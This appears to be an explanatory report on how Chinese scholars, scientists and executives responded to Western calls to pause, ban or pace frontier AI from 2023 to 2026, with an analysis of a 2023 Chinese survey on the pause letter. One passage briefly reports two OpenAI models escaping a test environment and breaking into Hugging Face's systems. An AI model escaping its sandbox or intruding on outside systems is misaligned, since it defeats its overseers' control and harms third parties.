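# Chinese Scholars' Responses to Western Calls to Pause or Halt Frontier AI

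## The Western calls to pause AI and the Chinese scholars who answer them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly American or Chinese. Since March 2023, Western scientists, campaigners and company heads have published a series of appeals to pause this work, ban its most ambitious goal, or slow it down. Chinese scholars of public policy and international relations, along with several scientists who advise the Chinese government on AI, have responded in journals, in newspapers and at conferences. A few signed the appeals. Others would accept limits on different terms, and some suspected that a slowdown would benefit whichever country was ahead. Their responses matter to some extent because no halt could be worldwide without China, and because academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the Chinese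 leadership.

### The four calls

The earliest call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

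The Future of Life Institute soon clarified its proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which said that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean a training run above some threshold of computing power. The institute also responded to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause, saying that six months was too short for that. This was meant to reassure readers who feared losing a lead, but a reader in Beijing could take it as an assurance that the ranking of countries would not change.

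On 22 October 2025 the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which made a larger demand than its earlier call but had a narrower target. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the first weeks of the campaign, the signatories included eight Nobel laureates, the American political figures Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The statement is very short and does not specify who would impose the ban, how much agreement among scientists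 counts as broad, or whose public has to consent.

The next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", was a statement by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies, published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a list copied by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later it had 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A little under half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

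The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing such work if that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are…*, connects the appeal's timing with a security breach that OpenAI had just disclosed. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She also reports the old objection that any pause would give China an advantage. The appeal was addressed only to the US government, so it involved China only as a party to some later arrangement.

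Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the July signatories, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must now improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models reliable could greatly reduce the danger.

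Amodei wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require Chinese cooperation, and that a coordinated slowdown need not end "the United States' lead in AI". He also urged Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents this passage alongside the Chinese reaction. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports his warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and the Foreign Ministry's complaint of "fearmongering" two days after the essay. Of the four calls, only this one combined a request for restraint with a request for measures against China, and Chinese scholars probably read the two together.

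### Pause, prohibition and pacing

English-language coverage often runs the calls together as demands to "stop AI". They ask for different things.

| Call | Asked of | What would stop or slow | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs; governments if the labs failed | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody by name | All development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public consents |
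| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government | Nothing yet; tools first, for possible later use | No date |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Companies first, then democratic governments, then authoritarian ones | The rate at which capabilities advance | No date; outside evaluators check safeguards along the way |

A pause is a temporary stop to training above a stated level, and the 2023 proposal set a time period for it. A prohibition would last until certain conditions were met, and since nobody can say when that will be, it might last for decades. But it would let developers keep improving any model short of superintelligence, so a country that was behind could keep catching up. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without halting it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the July signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

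Amodei thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools.

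Because the proposals differ, a Chinese objection to freezing everyone's position in 2023 does not necessarily apply to a ceiling that nobody had reached in 2025. Compliance would also have to be checked differently. Outsiders might be able to track large training runs, which need a great deal of computing power, but the speed of progress inside a company is hard to see without somebody in the building. That is why Amodei put evaluators first. This part of his scheme would also require the most from a Chinese company or the Chinese state.

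### The Chinese institutions

Much of what English readers know about the Chinese side comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The study puts Tsinghua University in Beijing at the centre of the Chinese side. Two of the university's institutes are most relevant here. The Institute for AI International Governance, led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, drafts recommendations for China's AI rules and studies those of other countries. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), headed by the former vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, focuses more on diplomacy. It has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Such meetings, in which experts from two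 countries talk without formally representing their governments, are known as Track 2 dialogues.

Andrew Yao also works at Tsinghua, where he runs a college of AI and an institute whose undergraduate class has supplied people to many of China's leading AI start-ups. Zeng Yi, listed on Western letters as Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Other scholars who discussed a pause work in Shanghai, at Fudan and Tongji universities.

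Since February 2025, many of the Beijing figures have used a common name in their dealings abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it alongside the AI summit in Paris and described it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Those institutes test frontier models, while CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. It lists Tsinghua's telephone number and address as its own. As of mid-2025, its main work was to represent China in international discussions, though some members test models independently. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of government support credible but could not determine the exact relationship.

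None of these people decides Chinese policy, but they can advise on it through several channels. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert committee under the science ministry that issued ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee. Fu's standing comes from her career in the Foreign Ministry, and Yao's comes partly from his scientific fame, for which Xi Jinping has praised him in a public letter. It is harder to establish how much their advice affects policy. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system, and Singer and colleagues see signs in a later speech by Xi that the CnAISDA circle may be influencing the top leadership. They also think that Beijing backs the association mostly because it wants a seat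 in global discussions, and that growth remains the leadership's first concern. A professor in this position can influence a policy document without having any say over how fast Chinese companies train their models.

Scientists and policy scholars overlap a good deal. Yao and Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and both have signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of Chinese and Western experts that Yao helps convene. But the two groups start from different concerns. Yao focuses on the danger from AI itself, and told a Shanghai conference in 2024, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Scholars of international relations are more likely to start by asking who proposes a limit, who would check it and who gains. Xue takes both approaches.

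### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English writing on AI, safety usually concerns harm that a system does by accident or through its own behaviour, and security concerns protection against hostile people. A Chinese text on *rengong zhineng anquan*, or AI *anquan*, may mean either or both. In December 2024, large Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated as "AI safety and security" in the official English version. Scott Singer, writing separately from his co-authors, took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between developers in the two countries on preventing catastrophe.

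Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, doubts it. He points to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month, and guard against 31 main *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity, come first on the list, so the regulator counts a model that discusses Taiwan's democratisation too freely as an *anquan* problem. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge contributed to the standards.

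Colville's evidence is strong for regulators and for companies that need a licence to operate, but weaker for the scholars. Readers can understand Yao on elimination, or the *Science* article on loss of control, without relying on the word *anquan*. It is sensible to identify the harm the writer has in mind, which may be a system that escapes its operators, a foreign attack, or a chatbot that strays from the party line. Word order can also be informative. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a "research network" rather than an association.

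### How far to trust each kind of source

A signature on a public statement is strong evidence that someone is willing to support its demand publicly, but poor evidence of their reasons. Except for the experts the Future of Life Institute consulted, the people who signed its 2023 letter first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with every word, and that pranksters had added false names in the first days. The absence of a Chinese scholar's name is even weaker evidence of their views, because they may have disagreed, never received the letter, or thought it unwise for an employee of a state university to join an American campaign.

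Journal articles are the best place to find out what an argument is because they give the reasoning at length. But their writers work under political influence. University presidents in China are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and research priorities stay in line with national objectives. An article that repeats an official slogan may reflect conviction or just courtesy. An article that departs from the official line, or adds a condition the government has not stated, probably carried more risk for its writer and deserves closer attention.

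Remarks quoted in state media need the most careful reading. When the *Global Times*, a party-run newspaper, answered Amodei in September 2026, its reporters quoted three researchers on a theme the newspaper had already chosen, that he wanted cooperation and containment at once. One was Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In Stan's account, she mainly observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That is true, and a supporter of pacing could say it as easily as an opponent. But her remark reads like a rejection because it appears between a commentator who called the proposal hostile and another who described AI companies as "strategic infrastructure". Such an article is good evidence of the message the newspaper wanted to send, but readers can infer little from it about what Xiao would say about a slowdown on other terms.

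Translation also filters what foreign readers see. A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* comes up, and someone has to decide which paragraphs to translate. A newsletter for Western AI-safety researchers and a newspaper looking for signs of hostility will pick different ones. The scholars whom foreigners quote most also speak English, have foreign co-authors and are invited to meetings in Paris or Geneva. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and an internationally connected circle later built CnAISDA. Chinese researchers who never attend such meetings may see the matter quite differently.

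## Chinese replies to the six-month pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public a week later, and the first Chinese replies appeared on 30 March. They came from company executives, who opposed a pause. In the following weeks, scientists and engineers who had signed the letter explained why, and two state newspapers printed comments supporting it. Scholars of policy and international relations seem to have written much less about it.

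### Who signed, and why

The best source on the signatories' reasons is the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, an article from early April based on interviews in mainland China and Hong Kong. Cai Hengjin, a professor at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, was worried about losing control of AI. He said some people had expected AI to take decades or even centuries to outgrow human imagination, but "we only have a couple of years". He thought it foolish to hope that a smarter AI would inherit only the good side of human nature, since ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language. He proposed that people use the remaining time to live alongside AI in the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds, and coach it to be good.

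Others had more everyday concerns. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology expected GPT-4 and larger models to raise productivity and put many people out of work. (His full name and post appear in Communications Today's reprint of the article, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*.) He signed in the hope of "a better system to coordinate LLM [large language model] development activities across big companies". He said he did not agree with everything in the letter, but the article does not give his objections. Zhao Yaxiong, a former Amazon employee who ran a cloud-software start-up, disliked the new habit of having ChatGPT grade research papers about chatbots, which he took as a sign that people had begun to let AI judge human work.

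Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong talked mainly about students. His university was about to ask them not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy on homework and assessment. "We're not banning this forever," he said, and he wanted students to learn about the technology eventually. The newspaper called the signatories AI experts in its headline, but an early copy of the signatory list, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), lists him as chair in materials science and engineering.

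Ngan's semester was a small version of the letter's proposed pause, a short stop during which people would write rules. But the letter's pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would not have kept ChatGPT out of a Hong Kong classroom or stopped anyone from grading papers with it. For Ngan or Zhao, it could at most have delayed the next model while universities caught up with the current one. So some of these signatories were asking for time to adjust rather than warning about machines escaping human control.

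Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose signature was genuine, unlike some of the early ones, explained his decision to sign more fully in an interview that the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* printed on 12 May (Shen 2023, *对话曾毅*, "A conversation with Zeng Yi"). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that favours an international halt, also records that he signed.

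Zeng told Shen that people had started experimenting too early and too aggressively, and that it was necessary to stop for six months and deal with some of the risks first. He said generative AI was moving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all rushing into large models, he said, and few of them talked about how to prevent harm. He did not think six months would be long enough to think the risks through and guard against them, but he considered the pause worth trying because doing something was much better than making no preparations. He also thought the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change.

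Zeng did not believe that GPT-4 was anywhere near human intelligence. In the same interview he described current AI as an information-processing tool that looks intelligent but has no real understanding. It could assist human decisions but not replace them, because it could not be responsible for anything. He was bothered that people in many fields were already trying to use it as a replacement, and that fake text and images were eroding trust. On Zeng's account, even a fairly stupid system can justify a pause if people rely on it before they have any safeguards, whereas in the usual Western case for a pause, the danger grows with the system's intelligence.

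Zeng was also worried about smarter systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and MIRI lists Zeng among the signatories. In July he told the United Nations Security Council that there was a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Between these two events, the *Global Times* published an article by him, which his institute reposted as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023). He wrote that "global safety should be jointly guarded" so that society could use AI while keeping its development steady and healthy. An official in Beijing could easily accept that sentence. It presents safety as something AI development needs, which is much milder than asking laboratories to stop.

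Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the letter, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three senior researchers. His signature is striking because his academy was one of the first Chinese organisations to build large language models. He had written about machines that might surpass the human brain and improve themselves in 2015, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the safety risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities.

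Huang's later remarks make his position less clear. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model. In the same interview Huang said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences rather than slow down capabilities, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. Signing the letter is compatible with this view if a pause gives people time to develop defences, but Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research.

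### The "suspension button" and the companies

On 3 April, the state-run English-language newspaper *China Daily* supported a pause in an unsigned comment, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (China Daily, 2023). The writer stated that "it is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems" and called this the only way to keep high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. The comment mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from 2017, and the more than 100 sets of principles that had followed, implying that there were already plenty of principles and that something firmer was now needed.

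The writer strongly endorsed a pause but did not say who should pause or mention any Chinese company. The caption of the photograph above the text, however, reported that leading Chinese companies did not want a pause or a slowdown.

*Science and Technology Daily*, another state newspaper, published *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* on 13 April (Gong, 2023). Gong Qian wrote that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit in which it is written is correct". She reported the criticism that it focused too much on hypothetical, long-term risks, and responded by citing existing harms, such as misinformation and cheating by students. OpenAI had said that "at some point" developers might need to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased computing power. Gong agreed with the letter that this point had come. She concluded that AI needed more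 regulation and law before it was too late, a weaker demand than a moratorium.

Several Chinese technology executives were at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual business and political conference on the island of Hainan, when the letter became news. China Daily (2023) reported that Du Lan, a senior vice-president of the speech-technology company iFlytek, said there that her company did not want to see "a stop or slowdown of GPT-4 related technology". She added that nobody can stop or reverse technology once it advances, and that companies should put more effort into safe and controllable AI. Shen Dou, an executive vice-president of the search company Baidu, said that Chinese companies should act as soon as possible instead of thinking too much. Baidu had recently launched Ernie Bot, one of the first Chinese rivals to ChatGPT, and iFlytek was working on a similar model.

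Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, gave the longest reply, in a post on the social network Weibo. Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (2023), in *China Daily*, summarises the post. Zhou argued that language models would bring a new industrial revolution and make countries more competitive, so China had to catch up. He said Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks. The Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) also quotes him: "I firmly believe that the greatest risk to security is the lack of development."

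Zhou's reply almost certainly relies on the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The letter was about harm from the AI systems themselves, while Zhou's concern was the security of a country that falls behind. Because the same word covers both, he could present his point as an answer to the letter. But a country can face both dangers at once, and falling behind does not make a powerful model controllable. Zhou conceded that something beyond human imagination had happened in the evolution of GPT, but he thought individuals no longer had any say in the matter.

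His estimate of a two-year gap also undermines the case for refusing. If Chinese companies needed two years to reach GPT-4, a six-month pause on training anything more powerful would not have restricted any of them. OpenAI would have had to stop, while its Chinese competitors could have continued and narrowed the gap. American opponents of the letter feared this. The Center for Data Innovation, a group with backing from Google and other companies, warned against "allowing China to gain an advantage", according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023). Some Chinese scholars later suspected the reverse, that a slowdown would protect the American lead.

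The executives were probably responding to a broader proposal than the letter's. Du spoke of stopping or slowing all technology related to GPT-4, although the letter's pause would not have affected most AI work. A longer or wider moratorium could eventually have affected Chinese companies. They also had products to sell and investors to reassure, and public caution about AI would not have helped with either.

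A few academics took the companies' side. Jin Xianmin, who researches quantum communication at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told the *Global Times* that nobody should call for a halt to technological progress, because human civilisation should be able to move forward. Justin Yifu Lin, an economist at Peking University, said at Boao that people should embrace technological change instead of worrying about it. He thought there might be fewer jobs, but people would have more opportunity to enjoy life. Neither addressed the letter's central claim that developers did not understand the systems they were building and could not reliably control them.

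State media carried both sides that spring. *China Daily* reported the companies' refusal and called for a pause four days later. The *Global Times* gave Zhou a sympathetic report in March and printed Zeng's warning in June. Editors probably had no instruction that settled how to treat the letter. The government's general position was already clear. On 24 February, science ministry officials had promised strong support for AI as a strategic industry, while the minister, Wang Zhigang, said that China also had to consider how to handle ChatGPT ethically. The *China Daily* comment shows that a writer could recommend a moratorium in a state newspaper, but not that Beijing was considering one.

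### What policy scholars wrote

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, gave the most developed response of any Chinese governance scholar. Shen interviewed him for an article that ran alongside the conversation with Zeng. Liang began with the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and by the time they can see those effects, it is often too late or too expensive to act.

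He was fairly relaxed about this dilemma. People had escaped it many times, he argued, by adjusting the rules as the technology developed. Manufacturers fitted cars with brakes before selling them in large numbers, and were still making them safer a century later, when they added airbags. He admitted that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, but thought governments had reacted in reasonable time. Britain had published a policy paper on AI, Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and on 11 April China's internet regulator had issued draft rules for generative AI.

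Liang thought the Chinese draft would restrain the technology by requiring developers to use reliable sources of data and tell people when AI had produced something, and by making them liable for any harm it did. He wanted regulators to then sort uses by risk, with strict control in dangerous fields and little more than labelling for office work and entertainment.

A supporter of the pause could use the same history to argue that brakes came before mass sales, and that the letter called for the equivalent of brakes before anyone built a more powerful model. The airbag is a better example for Liang, since people drove for decades without it and the industry learned from their accidents. Learning from accidents works as long as each one is small enough to learn from. It would fail against the disaster that Cai feared, which might leave nobody able to improve the rules.

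Liang and Zeng agreed about large language models. Liang compared intelligence to a sphere and said that the models covered only its surface, far from the core. They disagreed about whether institutions could keep up. Liang thought they were doing so, while Zeng thought that companies had already got ahead of them. Events within a few months or years could support either view, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than one about whether machines will ever think.

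Three writers at the University of Hong Kong's business school read the letter as a case for regulation. HKU Business School's *人工智能管制亟需全球合作* ("AI regulation urgently needs global cooperation"), which also appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper on 12 April 2023, describes the race between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all held back. A laboratory that builds the most advanced product gets the profit and the reputation, while most of the harm falls on other people. Caution is therefore not in a laboratory's interest, and companies in a free market will find it hard to escape this dilemma without government intervention.

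If the writers are right, a voluntary pause was unlikely to last, and the important part of the letter was its fallback, a government moratorium. But they saw the same difficulty between countries, because national interests were driving a contest for supremacy in AI. They thought it was hard to persuade leading laboratories or countries to slow down while others, or regulation, caught up. They recommended that governments start with undisputed principles and work towards binding international rules, but did not say whether six months was a sensible length for a pause.

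Tsinghua's two institutes published less than their later importance might suggest. On 7 April the Center for International Security and Strategy ran *专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (Tsinghua CISS, 2023) ("Experts call for a pause in AI development"), an instalment of a column that teaches English phrases from the news. It explains "moratorium", "hiatus" and "pump the brakes" with quotations from Western media. Its short introduction says that it would be very difficult to get the wider technology world to agree to a pause and that governments were unlikely to act quickly.

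In May the Institute for AI International Governance posted a short item on its English website, *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University, 2023). Russell, who had signed the letter, sat on the institute's academic committee. Institutes often promote their members' work, so the item shows only that the institute was willing to publicise the case for a pause. Its deputy dean preferred graded regulation.

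There are few known comments from Fu Ying, Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi or the cyber-policy specialist Lu Chuanying on the letter in 2023 or early 2024, though Chinese journals may well contain some. Several specialists were working on international rules. In October 2023 a team mainly from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank, published the study *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building international rules for the development of AI") (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Feng Shuai, another international-relations scholar, was one of its seven authors. Its chapters deal with the general trend in rule-making, the fields that the rules cover, Chinese values in AI governance, and how China could take part.

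The recorded Chinese reaction to the letter came mainly from scientists and business executives. Supporters treated it as a safety proposal or a reason to regulate, while the executives saw it as an obstacle to progress. None of them described it as a move against China, which is not very surprising, since the letter did not mention China or ask for export controls, and the pause covered only systems more powerful than any Chinese companies could then build.

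Chinese media reported suspicion of a commercial motive, but it came from the West. The state broadcaster CGTN took *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* largely from Reuters. In the article, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell complained that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters. The article also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who laughed at the idea that Elon Musk was trying to slow down his competitors.

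All of these people had a title or company that made their opinions newsworthy. Meanwhile, Zeng and three colleagues asked a wider group about the pause in an online questionnaire, which 566 people across China had answered by 4 April. They published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023).

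## What 566 Chinese respondents thought of the 2023 letter

A questionnaire by Zeng Yi and his colleagues gives a rough measure of Chinese opinion on the letter beyond the people newspapers interviewed. Two research centres that Zeng runs posted the questionnaire online within days of the letter's publication. The respondents were anonymous and came from most of China's provinces.

The main question was whether respondents supported the letter's six-month pause. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published only percentages, but multiplying them by 566 gives the number of people who chose each answer.

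| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause above GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would work | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unaccounted for | 6.88% | 39 |

The 39 people in the last row may have skipped the question or given some other answer. Zeng's team did not explain the gap.

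Supporters of the two kinds of pause outnumbered opponents by 187 to 173, a difference of about two and a half percentage points. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four points on each figure, so the survey cannot establish which side was larger.

The 167 doubters are harder to classify as for or against a pause, because the answer options combined whether a pause was desirable with whether it would work. Someone who wanted a pause but expected OpenAI to ignore it could have chosen the fourth answer, and so could someone who disliked the idea. The share of respondents who would have welcomed a pause that worked could therefore be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds.

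### Differences between fields

People who worked on large models were the most opposed, with 45.71% of them against a pause. One sentence in the published results reverses this, saying 45.71% of the opponents were large-model practitioners, but a later sentence corrects it. More than 24% of these practitioners still supported pausing models more powerful than GPT-4, and adding those who wanted to pause all large models brings the total above 27%. Zeng's team thought this support was notable because these people had the most to lose from a pause.

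Respondents in psychology and cognitive science, in health and biology, and in the humanities and social sciences were more favourable to a pause than those in AI and computer science, and more worried about how large models would affect society. Psychology and cognitive science had the highest share of respondents who expected a negative effect, at 23.52%.

Some of these groups were probably very small. Zeng's team did not give their sizes in the text, but we can guess them from the percentages. Among large-model practitioners, 45.71% opposed a pause and 81.43% wanted mandatory rules, and both figures fit a group of 70 people. In health and biology, 15.38% thought large models were bad for them personally, which matches two people out of 13. The figure for psychology is very close to four out of 17. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but if these guesses are right, one or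 two more respondents could have changed the order of the fields.

### Opposing a pause and wanting binding rules

The respondents agreed about regulation far more than about the pause. About 514 of the 566 (90.81%) said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in services to society. Of the 173 who opposed the pause, 143 (82.66%) said the same.

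These two views are compatible because the pause would have stopped companies from training new models, while the framework would have applied to models that people were already using. Enforcement also matters, because the Chinese government could impose a framework on any company operating in China but could not make an American laboratory stop training.

About 84% of respondents expected continued work on large models to be good for them, and 86% expected it to be good for society. Only about 79 people did not expect society to benefit, so at least 108 of the 187 supporters of the pause did. They presumably wanted the technology eventually and were asking for a delay.

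Zeng's team went further than the answers in concluding that the opponents saw a governance framework as the key to solving the problem. The respondents said they would support a framework, not that it would be enough, and the question did not say what the framework would contain or who would enforce it. It is easy to approve of ethics and safety in general, but some of the 143 might have changed their minds about a framework that barred companies from releasing any model whose behaviour they could not explain. In 2023, such a rule could have kept every large model off the market and so amounted to a pause.

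### The reasons on each side

Explaining their answers in their own words, supporters of a pause wrote that nobody could see inside models like GPT-4 or explain what they did. They worried about losing control of AI, about people misusing it, and about unemployment. Some feared that AI could enslave or destroy humanity, or asked what people should do if a large model became conscious. Others wrote that AI was developing too fast and that regulators had no effective way to deal with it yet.

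Zeng's team pooled the opponents' and doubters' reasons, so readers cannot tell which group gave which. Some thought the benefits of large models outweighed the drawbacks, or that China should respond to the challenges without stopping development. Others said that a real stop was impossible and that "calling for a pause is just a show". A few thought that large models were overrated, that worrying about them was therefore pointless, and that the state should not favour them in its investments.

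Different things would persuade the people who raised these objections. A reliable way to check that laboratories had stopped might persuade someone who thinks a stop is impossible, but not someone who thinks large models do more good than harm. Those who found large models unimpressive might change their minds if the models improved, and the models have improved a great deal since April 2023.

Rivalry between countries hardly appears in the responses. Zeng's team reported only one comment about it, from the supporters' side, which was that large models are dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. They attributed it to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person in 566, so it was probably a single remark. Respondents also warned against "malicious competition", but their concern was that it leads to monopolies and secrecy.

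This is weak evidence that suspicion of American motives was not the respondents' first reaction in the week after the letter. The survey had no question about the United States, and the published results are four researchers' summary of the comments.

### Who answered

Zeng's team did not say how they found their respondents. For an earlier survey, conducted between May and July 2021 and reported in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) posted a public link and shared it with friend groups and on WeChat Moments, the feed of China's main messaging app. If the team did the same in 2023, many respondents would have been friends and colleagues of AI researchers, or friends of those colleagues. The results fit this, since 92.05% of the 2023 respondents had heard of giant AI models before they took part.

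Zeng had signed the letter, so people who shared his concerns may have been more likely to receive the survey link. That would tend to exaggerate support for a pause, yet only a third of respondents supported one. AI researchers were less favourable than others and were probably over-represented, which could have biased the results the other way. It is impossible to tell which effect was stronger without knowing how the link was shared.

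The survey is also of little use for studying scholars of policy and international relations, because it groups any who took part with historians and philosophers under humanities and social sciences. The 2021 survey has the same weakness. About 55 of its 1,032 respondents (5.33%) were scholars of the humanities and social sciences.

The earlier results show the same mixture of enthusiasm and fear. Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", meaning both human-level AI and superintelligence. They found that 77.13% of respondents thought people should develop it and 68.41% thought it posed a risk to human existence. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both opinions. Social scientists and humanities scholars were the least keen, though 63.64% of them still favoured development. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years, which may explain why many supported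 developing it despite the risk.

Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, not large language models, and most of their respondents wanted it. Fu (2025) misreads the survey in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, citing it as showing that most Chinese experts have negative attitudes to large language models.

Fu's better evidence is a collection of remarks by Chinese professors and officials. Mei Hong of Peking University complained that people exaggerate isolated successes, and Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build general AI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Some of the 2023 respondents similarly thought large models were overrated. People who doubt that the technology is worth the money have little reason to want a pause for safety.

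### The American comparison

Ten days after the Chinese count, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked the American public a similar question. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. The polling company YouGov had found higher support, between 58% and 61%. Elsey and Moss thought their wording was more neutral because they told people that some technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed.

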